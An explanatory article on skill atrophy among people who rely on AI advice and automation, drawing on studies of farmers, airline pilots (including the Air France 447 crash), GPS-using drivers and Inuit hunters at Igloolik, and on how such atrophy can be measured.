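# Skill atrophy in populations that rely on AI advice for their livelihoods

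## What skill atrophy is and how it can be measured

Skill atrophy is the decline of an ability through lack of practice. Interest in it has grown because people who earn their living by judgement, such as farmers, pilots, drivers, clinicians and small traders, can now get much of that judgement from software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

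Suppose a farmer has asked an AI assistant on her phone about every spray for three seasons. Whether to spray, when and with what are livelihood decisions, meaning that someone's income or subsistence depends on them. She used to walk the rows, turn leaves over, count insects and remember what had worked the year before. Sometimes she asked a visiting agent from an extension service, a public or charitable service that advises farmers. Now she sends the assistant a photograph instead. If her phone breaks in the fourth season, how well can she still make these decisions herself?

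The basic measure of skill atrophy is unassisted performance, which is how well someone does a task without the tool. There is little direct evidence on farmers who rely on AI advice. Most of what researchers know about unpractised skills comes from plant operators, soldiers, medical trainees and laboratory volunteers, and has to be applied to farmers with some care.

Deskilling is the loss of skill across an occupation or community. It can happen without anyone forgetting anything, if experienced workers retire and newcomers never learn. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a tool does the task from the start. The farmer's daughter may be an example, since she has only ever seen her mother send the photograph. Medical writers use the terms slightly differently. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) also applies "deskilling"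 to an individual doctor's loss of skill, and uses "upskilling inhibition" for cases where trainees miss the difficult cases they would have learned from.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering a route, to a tool. People have always done it, often sensibly. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, argues that losing a skill is no cause for alarm when someone chooses to let it go and it has no further value to them, as with long division after the arrival of the calculator. But nobody chooses atrophy in a single decision. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill.

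Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when the advice is wrong. People can show it without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that experts show it too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Whether it causes atrophy, results from it, or both is unsettled. Natali and colleagues found that some medical papers treat over-reliance as the cause of lost skill and others as the result.

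### What the farmer might have lost

Skill atrophy can affect the ability to do a task and the separate ability to judge advice about it. For a farmer dealing with a pest, doing the task means finding it, deciding whether there is enough of it to justify a spray, and choosing the product and the dose. She might no longer be able to work out a treatment from scratch but still see at once that the AI assistant has mistaken a nutrient shortage for a disease. She may also lose both abilities. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of hospital staff who used an AI planning tool, found that they had become less sharp at planning by hand and checking quality. One physicist told the researchers, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." That is partly lost confidence, which would make her checking less useful even if her knowledge were perfect.

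Lapsed attention is different from lost knowledge. A farmer who has stopped walking her rows does not know the crop's current state, however much she knows about crops. She can probably catch up in a morning, whereas lost knowledge may take seasons to rebuild, so it matters which of the two a test has detected.

Some knowledge is spread across a village rather than held by any one farmer. Villagers learn about a new product partly through their own trials and observations (environmental learning) and partly by copying others or being taught by them (social learning). If every household asks the same assistant, there may be fewer trials to observe and fewer neighbours worth copying. Testing farmers one at a time could miss this loss entirely, since each might do about as well as before on the pests she already knows.

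### How fast unpractised skills fade

Psychologists have studied skill atrophy for more than a century, at first on themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, recounts how an early investigator named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Those early studies generally found that people performed worse after a break, but relearned the skill in less time than they had first needed.

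The most often cited figures come from Arthur and colleagues (1998), who pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. As Tatel reports these figures, people tested within a day of training had lost almost no skill, while those who had gone a year or more without practice had lost an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person after that loss would score at about the eighth percentile of the group's results at the end of training. Loss averaged 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed (1.02 against 0.33).

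Half of the data points behind these averages came from gaps in use of a week or less, and only 2% came from gaps longer than a year. The mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which is very different from diagnosing disease in a leaf. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger and later analysis, drew on 457 reports and covered only skills with a physical component. People who did not use their skills lost half of what they had gained in training after about six and a half months when researchers measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed.

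Mental skills fade faster than physical ones partly because people drill them less. Learners first work out the rules of a task, then apply them with fewer and fewer errors, and with enough repetition can do the task with hardly any attention. Tatel observes that most people never reach that last stage in training, although soldiers who repeatedly strip and reassemble a rifle do. Steering or tracking also involves many repetitions in each session, whereas a procedure with a fixed sequence includes each step only once. Mental skills also depend on remembered knowledge, which is harder to recall the less often people recall it.

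The evidence on fixed procedures is less consistent than the evidence on mental tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, found more decay with longer disuse, heavier mental demands and fixed-sequence tasks. Arthur and colleagues had found less decay in fixed-sequence tasks (a loss of 0.71) than in continuous tasks (1.04), which they attributed to most of the continuous tasks in their sample also being mental ones. Airline pilots fit the broader pattern of greater decay in mental skills, as they retain their hand-flying better than the thinking that goes with it.

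This evidence suggests that making decisions about spraying is a skill that fades relatively quickly, because it is mostly mental, depends on accuracy, and is used too few times a year to become automatic. The actual rate is harder to infer, because much of the research followed people who had only just learned a task and then stopped doing it altogether, whereas a farmer may have twenty years of experience and still be in the field most days.

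### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the easy decisions and leaves people the hard ones, which is why disuse matters. The paper is about operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can specify, and the operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to step in when something goes wrong. The operator therefore faces the rare, abnormal cases without the daily routine that used to keep her ready for them.

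Bainbridge examined the operator's abilities separately. Without practice, operators lose the fine timing that manual control requires, so a once-experienced operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target, and then cannot tell whether the fault or her own clumsiness is the cause. Diagnosis depends on knowledge that develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked; classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Operators also keep track of what the plant is doing, and those on manual control would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, which someone called to an emergency has no time to do.

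Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where little happens, and an operator told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also hard to see on what basis the operator should overrule it.

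Two of the paper's remarks bear directly on farming communities. One was a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The other was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. Gan and Gan have since simulated this second problem with an organisation that decides how much human practice to pay for. With a mediocre automatic checker, people and tool together catch 86.8% of errors, and people alone catch 75.0% at the moment the checker fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because keeping people in practice is no longer worth the expense. Retraining then narrows the gap to 6 points after ten periods. These results are simulated and have not been observed in practice, but they show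 that the loss of skill does not depend on carelessness, since the simulated organisation foresees it and accepts it.

The argument needs some adjustment for AI advice because an adviser, unlike an autopilot, leaves the user to carry out the task. A farmer who takes AI advice on spraying still mixes the tank and carries the sprayer, so she keeps practising those manual skills. But she stops practising diagnosis, which the retention studies suggest is easier to lose.

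### Testing for atrophy

People's results with an AI tool are little evidence of whether their own skills have declined. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, says of software developers that "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". To measure atrophy, a researcher has to test the same people before they get the tool and again later without it. There should also be a comparison group that never had it.

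Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity of interest as the "skilling effect". At a given time t it is

skilling effect = (average outcome at t of people assisted until t, then left without the tool) − (average outcome at t of people never assisted).

A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive value suggests that people have learned from the tool. The proposed trial would estimate this value by randomly assigning people to always have the tool, never have it, start using it at staggered dates, or stop using it at staggered dates. Most trials lack a group that stops. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the tool was removed.

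Suppose the farmer made the right call 70% of the time before she had the assistant and now makes it 60% of the time without it. If similar farmers who never had an assistant are still at 70%, she has lost ten percentage points through disuse. If they have also dropped to 60%, something other than the assistant, such as a new pest, probably caused the decline. If she is still at 70% but they have climbed to 80%, the skilling effect is minus ten points because she has missed out on learning. This is harmful but is not atrophy, and researchers can distinguish the two only if they measured her skill before she had the assistant.

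In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a short experiment with logic puzzles, participants who never asked the AI for help improved substantially from the first phase to the last. In the last phase, when no one had AI, they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for those who had asked for help earlier.

But the participants had chosen for themselves whether to ask the AI for help. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, in which case some of the gap between those who asked and those who did not already existed. Similarly, farmers who take up an assistant may be younger, richer or less confident than those who do not. Motivation is a second confound. People who have just lost a convenient tool may not try as hard, and in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) participants skipped more problems once the AI was gone. A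 skipped problem lowers the score as much as a failed one, even if the person could have solved it.

Case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases people face, can also change between the two measurements. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this objection to a much-discussed colonoscopy study, in which the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find anything. The problem is worse in farming because no two seasons bring the same weather and pests.

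Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to teams in random order and testing everyone on new cases with known answers. For farmers, the cases might be photographs or leaf samples. The test has to count needless sprays as well as missed infestations, because a farmer who always answers "spray" will never miss an infestation. It also has to be large, since Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with an error and 100 without are too few to detect a modest loss of skill over one period.

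### When the help outweighs the loss

Even a proven loss may be worth bearing. Let a be the rate of success with the tool, u0 the rate without it before exposure, u1 the rate without it after exposure, and q the share of occasions on which the tool is missing. Compared with never having had it, the user gains a − u0 each time the tool is there and loses u0 − u1 each time it is not:

net gain = (1 − q)(a − u0) − q(u0 − u1)

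Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

q = (a − u0) / (a − u1)

With a = 80%, u0 = 70% and u1 = 60%, break-even is 10/20, or 50%, so the assistant leaves the farmer worse off only if it is unavailable more than half the time. If it is unavailable one time in ten, she still comes out 8 points ahead, so on these numbers atrophy is a weak reason not to use it.

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs, however. If she would have improved to 75% on her own over three seasons, u0 should be 75%, and the break-even point falls to 25%. The formula also weights every occasion equally. Bainbridge pointed out that people have to rely on their own skill when things are going badly. If a decision made without the tool matters four times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls from the original 50% to 20%.

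The formula leaves out wrong advice that goes unnoticed. It treats a as fixed, but part of the 80% may come from the farmer correcting the assistant. If the assistant is right 70% of the time and she catches and corrects a third of its mistakes, a is 80%. If she catches none after years of trusting it, a falls to 70%, her starting accuracy, and she gains nothing from the assistant even if it never fails to answer. A test that only took the assistant away would not detect this.

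The formula also doesn't account for correlated failure, in which an error or outage hits many users at once because they rely on the same source. In one village, a different tenth of the farmers might lose the assistant each week, while in another, all the farmers might lose it together for a tenth of the season. The average is the same in both, but a farmer who loses the assistant in the first village can ask a neighbour who still has it, whereas farmers in the second are all down to 60% in the same weeks, perhaps with the same pest in every field. Predicting what happens next in the second village would require a model of the whole population.

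## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with flight computers for decades and must pass regular checks to keep flying. If supervising a machine is enough to keep people in practice, pilots should have kept their skills.

Before departure, the pilots enter the route into the flight management computer as a list of waypoints, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and automatically moves on to each new waypoint. A flight director calculates the steering and displays it as crossbars on the main screen, while the autopilot and autothrottle move the controls. Another system monitors the instruments and warns of failures. The pilots supervise, for example by checking a new course against the chart and roughly calculating where the descent should begin. The news service Inside Science reported that heavy traffic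 near the destination usually forces a change of plan. The crew then has to understand what the automation is doing.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether supervising the autopilot maintains a pilot's own skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They started from a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Those pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and picturing where they were. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying, and in principle they can follow everything the computer does.

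The 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained extensively in flying on basic instruments and navigating by radio beacon. Eleven switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director. None practised navigating without the computer.

In the simulator, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is the climb away from an abandoned landing. They flew the arrival with full automation, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand with instruments alone. They flew the approach and missed approach only in the two hand-flown ways. They also had to navigate by radio beacon with the flight management computer off. The copilot worked for the researchers and followed orders but gave no advice. The table shows errors large enough to matter in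 operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hand-flying the arrival on bare instruments: course | 1 of 48 |
| Hand-flying the arrival on bare instruments: altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Hand-flying the arrival on bare instruments: speed | 7 of 48 |
| Navigating without the computer: reaching the beacon | 1 of 16 |
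| Navigating without the computer: altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Navigating without the computer: setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Navigating without the computer: finding the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Navigating without the computer: heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

On the arrival, the pilots did not fly significantly worse by hand than with the autopilot, which had four speed errors in 48. The results for the missed approach were less reassuring, as pilots strayed from their target speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one hand-flown version and 2 of 32 in the other.

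The navigation errors were more serious. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it, and the altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned it correctly and 15 reached the beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

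The researchers also staged three instrument failures, with the usual warnings disabled. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Only nine pilots worked out that the heading indicator was wrong. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also set off the warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times.

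Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so they inferred atrophy rather than measuring it. The inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 pilots had once practised it. The pilots' handling of instrument failures is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well they would have coped earlier in their careers.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with full automation, 12% when hand-flying with the flight director and 7% when hand-flying on instruments alone. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that a companion study from the same sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during the quiet periods that automation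 is supposed to free for planning ahead.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76), but mind-wandering had no measurable link with handling errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots have stopped following the flight in their heads when the computer is on, and so lose practice. Distraction on the day is a less likely explanation for the navigation errors, since unrelated thoughts took up only 5% of the time once the computer was off. But with 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, if pilots who find a flight hard to follow stop trying to follow it sooner.

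### Does hand-flying really hold up?

In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

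*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits that apply in a licence test.

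The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann partly addressed this by including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had already found that recent hand-flying affected performance more than long-term experience did. Airspeed control was among the skills that suffered.

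These findings can be reconciled with the 747 study. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, but the licence limit is one dot, partway along it. A pilot could therefore fail the licence test without making a course error by their count. Their 16 pilots were also volunteers, and Haslbeck and colleagues suspect that volunteers for such experiments tend to be more skilled. Casner and colleagues themselves describe the pilots' handling as somewhat rusty. It seems that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose precision but can usually still keep the aircraft roughly where it should be, whereas in navigation they miss whole steps.

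### Planning a flight by hand

None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to automation, so the pilots who used it most may have differed in other ways. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) describes a randomised experiment on flight planning, the calculations a pilot makes before departure. A preliminary study of how pilots do this work had identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade.

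In Volz's *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, participants planned a flight five times, once every two weeks. One group always planned by hand, and another alternated between manual and automated planning. The third group planned by hand the first time, used automation the next three times and returned to manual planning for the last. When they returned to it, manual planning took longer and felt more demanding. Volz concludes that calculation and estimation skills had degraded within nine weeks and that using the automated aid had not been enough to maintain them.

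People would probably forget some of this in two months without planning any flights, but the participants had kept planning flights with software, and that did not work as practice. Planning with software is also closer to taking AI advice than flying on autopilot is. However, three automated sessions are very little exposure, and the experiment cannot show what would happen to someone with years of manual planning experience.

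### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation authority's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) attributes the start of the emergency to ice crystals, which probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, in turbulence and close to the highest altitude the aircraft could sustain. Their speed readings were false, and the flight controls had switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall.

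The false readings lasted about a minute at most. In a simulation, investigators found that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its altitude would have changed little. Instead, he pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. Recovery required lowering the nose, but he mostly held the stick back or in neutral. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

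Both copilots said that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which tells the crew what nose angle and thrust to set. No one mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying may have thought the plane was going too fast.

Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent example of a lack of manual flying skill. The investigators' evidence suggests that missing training mattered at least as much as lost skill. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure at high altitude. Since the autopilot normally flies the cruise, this looks more like never-skilling than atrophy. The copilots had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, but at low altitude and with the warning expected. Their knowledge of stalls may well have faded,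 though nobody had measured whether it had.

The cockpit's design made the situation harder to understand. It displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director reappeared at times with a command to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low for the system to treat its other readings as valid. At least twice, the pilot lowered the nose, which restarted the warning, and then pulled back, which silenced it.

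BEA also examined 13 similar losses of airspeed on other Airbus flights. It found no sign that any of those crews had applied the procedure, and four had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet all of them kept the aircraft under control, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude changed by about a thousand feet or less. BEA attributes the Air France pilot's excessive first inputs to surprise, the unusual control mode and the lack of practice at high altitude. An internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills, so atrophy may have contributed. But the accident is better evidence for Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases than for the loss of a skill these pilots once had.

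### How the profession responded

After the crash, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular exercises in hand-flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and better training for surprise. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews what regulators have done. In 2013, the European regulator recommended manual flying exercises in all recurrent training, and hand-flying on ordinary flights where feasible. The US regulator issued similar advice and in 2017 recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. Since 2019, training to prevent and recover from a loss of control has been mandatory. But pilots can still go a year between proficiency checks, no rule requires them to hand-fly regularly during that time, and the hand-flown part of a check is usually brief.

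Older recency rules limit how long a pilot can go without flying. In the United States, the limit is almost two years for flying by sight without passengers, but six months for flying on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. The difference reflects the early finding that mental skills fade faster. But these rules address pilots who stop flying, so they do little to help a busy airline pilot whose computer does the navigating.

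The best evidence for more hand-flying comes from the studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. Neither study tested whether extra practice improves pilots' flying. Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with the flight director on, as most of their pilots did, is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Hand-flying also does nothing for navigation skills if the computer is still managing the route.

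Evidence on simulator training is discouraging. Seven of the sixteen Boeing 747 pilots had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, and they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had four simulator sessions a year, but their latest two had focused more on command decisions than on manual flying. The Air France copilots had practised an airspeed failure a few months before the accident, but without the many messages they later faced. More frequent sessions with the same scenario would probably not have helped them much.

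Incident reports had already alerted Airbus, Air France and the regulators to the icing problem. They concentrated on replacing the probes, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. They assumed the airspeed procedure covered the remaining risk. Because the earlier flights had ended safely, they did not notice that crews were repeatedly failing to use it. BEA found that many crew reports were too imprecise to reveal such problems, and that the large number of reports made it hard to pick out the important ones.

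It is unclear whether the newer rules have made flying safer. Leonidov counted 73 loss-of-control incidents and accidents on commercial jets from 2010 to 2024, of which 41 involved poor manual flying, late recognition or wrong control inputs. These categories do not separate skills that pilots had lost from skills they had never learned, and a total for 15 years cannot show whether the training required since 2019 has helped. Leonidov also models how often pilots need to practise, assuming that mental flying skills decline by 30% in four months. At that rate, the skills would fall below 80% of their original level, the minimum he sets, after about two and a half months. But he attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested their pilots only once and reported no rate of decline.

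## Drivers, hunters and sailors who navigate by satellite

The pilots in the Boeing 747 study could still tune a radio beacon, but many lost track of where they were. Drivers now leave it to a phone or dashboard screen to keep track of their position, and they never have to prove that they can manage without it. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of US satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. People also use the name for the software that plans a route and announces the turns.

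A driver who follows GPS through a strange town may never learn its layout. This is missing knowledge rather than atrophy, and a few days of driving without GPS would probably supply it. Atrophy would mean that years of GPS use had made the driver worse at learning new places.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested for this more general decline in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week.

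People who navigate unaided can build a mental map by remembering where landmarks lie in relation to one another, or they can memorise a chain of responses, such as "left at the church, then right". The chain is quick to follow and needs little thought, but it doesn't help when a road is closed. Following GPS directions is much like following a chain of responses, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy users to rely less on mental maps even with the device off.

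They used two virtual mazes to find out. In one, 12 paths led out from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects. Participants who remembered that an object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who remembered "go left when I see the pyramids" went wrong. The other maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from four of them, then had to find the other four without going back down the first ones. Afterwards, they drew a map of the maze and described the landmarks they had noticed.

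The researchers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from a detailed interview. People with more hours drew slightly worse maps (a correlation of −0.22), noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and did worse when they first encountered the new pairs of paths (−0.22), but they learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else. A correlation of −0.22 is weak, with GPS use accounting for about 5% of the differences between people.

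About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 back. They had not planned a follow-up, and many participants had been students who had since moved away, so only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply in map drawing (−0.52) and on the second attempt at the new pairs of paths (−0.68), which tests whether people learn from their mistakes on the first attempt. GPS use had almost no relationship with decline on the first attempt (0.05).

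With only 13 people, the follow-up could detect a strong relationship but not measure its strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.68 runs from −0.91 (nearly perfect) to −0.10 (almost nothing). Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 22 correlations for the follow-up. Seven were statistically significant by a resampling method, but only four exceed the magnitude of about 0.6 that the usual two-sided test requires in a group this small. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation, but the measures overlap, so a few unusual people could have shifted several correlations together. Dahmani and Bohbot themselves caution against strong conclusions.

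It is also unclear whether anyone became worse at navigating. The correlations would look the same if all 13 had done better on their second visit because they remembered the mazes, and light GPS users had improved the most. All 13 had used GPS during the three years, so there was no comparison group of people who had gone without it.

People may also use GPS heavily because they were already poor navigators. Dahmani and Bohbot consider this unlikely, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings had no link with performance in the eight-path maze, and people who rated themselves highly made more mistakes on the new pairs of paths. The ratings therefore cannot show that heavy and light users started out equally able.

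Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 people in two studies for *How is GPS used?*. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower and were more anxious about finding their way. They also did worse at learning the layout of a virtual environment, though only the smaller, in-person group took that test. These results don't show whether relying on GPS weakens navigation skills or people with weaker skills rely on it more. Both could happen if people who doubt their ability use GPS, practise less and then have more reason to doubt it.

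Participants most often reported using GPS for arrival times and traffic, which a mental map cannot provide. They also used it less in places they knew. Hours of GPS use are therefore a crude measure of how much navigation someone has given up.

### What the pooled studies can show

Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. They separated three outcomes:

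| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place's layout | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding (choosing and following a route) | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people only while they were using GPS. The GPS users did better than people with other help or none in six of these experiments and worse in two. The wayfinding result seems to suggest that GPS leaves the most practical ability intact, but none of the eight measured how well people find their way without it.

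The remaining experiment tested people's wayfinding before and after three months in which they wore glasses displaying GPS directions for about three hours a week. Their wayfinding did not change significantly. This is the closest the review comes to a direct test of atrophy, but participants used GPS much less than a working driver would, and Miola and colleagues rated the experiment as having a high risk of bias.

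Findings on how well GPS users learn places also depend on the method. In six experiments, some people learned an area with GPS, while others had a map, verbal directions or no help. The GPS users learned less in two experiments, did better on at least one measure in two, and showed no difference in the other two. In one of the experiments where they did better, they still had the GPS during the test. In one where they learned less, participants walked six routes, and the GPS users were worse at sketching where they had been and pointing back to the start than people who had first walked the routes with a guide.

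All five studies that correlated GPS use with knowledge of a place found that people who used GPS more knew less, but this may be because poor navigators use GPS more. Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. The evidence that people learn less about a place when they navigate it with GPS is therefore mixed, and the evidence that they lose the ability to learn new places is weaker.

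### Hunters around Igloolik

Inuit hunters who make a navigation error can waste fuel, lose their catch or die. In *Old Routes, New Trails*, Aporta (2003) describes how GPS arrived in Igloolik, a settlement on a small island in the Canadian Arctic. He travelled with hunters, recorded their routes and interviewed them. He wrote the chapter on GPS with Eric Higgs, and they published a later version in 2005.

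The land around Igloolik is low, with few conspicuous landmarks, and ice covers the sea for much of the year. Magnetic compasses work poorly so close to the magnetic pole, and older hunters rarely used maps. They described directions with 16 bearings based on four winds. The most important wind, Uangnaq, blows from the west-north-west. A wind can shift without a traveller noticing, so hunters steered by the snowdrifts that Uangnaq had shaped. They also used stars, tides, currents, the movements of animals and the look of the horizon. They knew hundreds of place names and the routes that earlier generations had used to cross the land and ice safely.

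Boys learned all this on the move. During a tea break or after a hunt, an older companion would ask them where certain places lay. Dog teams were slow and quiet enough for people to talk as they travelled. By the time GPS appeared in the mid-1990s, families had already moved from camps into a permanent settlement, children were at school, adults with jobs hunted at weekends, and snowmobiles had replaced most of the dogs.

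Aporta met a 17-year-old who had spent an afternoon looking for a broken snowmobile that his father had left on the land. His father had directed him by place names and winds, but snow had covered the machine and he could not find it. Aporta had stored its position, so he printed a map, and the next day the young man went straight to it. His difficulty looks like never-skilling, but GPS can hardly have been the main cause, because receivers had been rare for most of his childhood. The hunter Theo Ikummaq told Aporta that even some men his own age relied on GPS because their fathers had never taken them out to teach them.

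GPS was especially useful for finding an exact spot. The older methods bring a hunter close to a place, so he usually aims for something large, such as the shore of a lake, and follows it to his cabin. On one trip, a hunter had to leave a sled on a featureless plain. Two days later, he used a distant hill and the snowdrifts to lead the party back to the area. Aporta's receiver showed that the sled was 0.9 km to the north. Without the receiver, the hunter would have driven in widening circles until he found the sled.

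Experienced hunters often kept GPS for the last step, finding the exact spot once they were close. An elder named Airut once led a party back to a cabin through a blizzard, when they could see only a few feet ahead. He knew that a companion had stored the cabin's position, but he asked for it only after they had reached the right lake. Hunters who used GPS this way avoided a search at the end and still practiced navigating.

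GPS also removed some dangers and saved hunters time and fuel. When fog on the sea ice hides the drifts and the horizon, even skilled hunters usually stop and wait, but GPS lets them continue. Walrus hunters in boats may chase an animal in circles out of sight of land, and they have to save enough fuel for the journey home. With GPS, they can head straight for camp instead of using up fuel looking for the shore.

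The receivers showed where a destination was but not whether the way there was safe, so following a straight line could lead onto thin ice. One crew returning through thick fog with two walruses had both an elder and a GPS receiver on board. The elder pointed to Igloolik in the same direction as the receiver, but he insisted on following the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct course. George Qulaut, who was driving the boat, told Aporta that the direct course would have left them stuck in the ice.

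An elder named Alianakuluk described a similar problem during a search for an overdue traveller. The man with the receiver was leading the party through a blizzard, straight towards the place they had agreed to search. Alianakuluk realised they were heading for pressure ridges, where the ice had buckled into rough walls, and perhaps for the edge of the fixed ice. He could correct the course only because he knew the ice. He took over, steered by the snowdrifts and reached the same place by a detour.

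At a meeting in March 2001, Igloolik's elders said they admired GPS but worried about younger people relying on it. They pointed out that a receiver can break, that young people might not learn the older skills, and that someone without experience could follow a straight course onto thin ice. In winter, the screen could also freeze within seconds of leaving a hunter's clothing.

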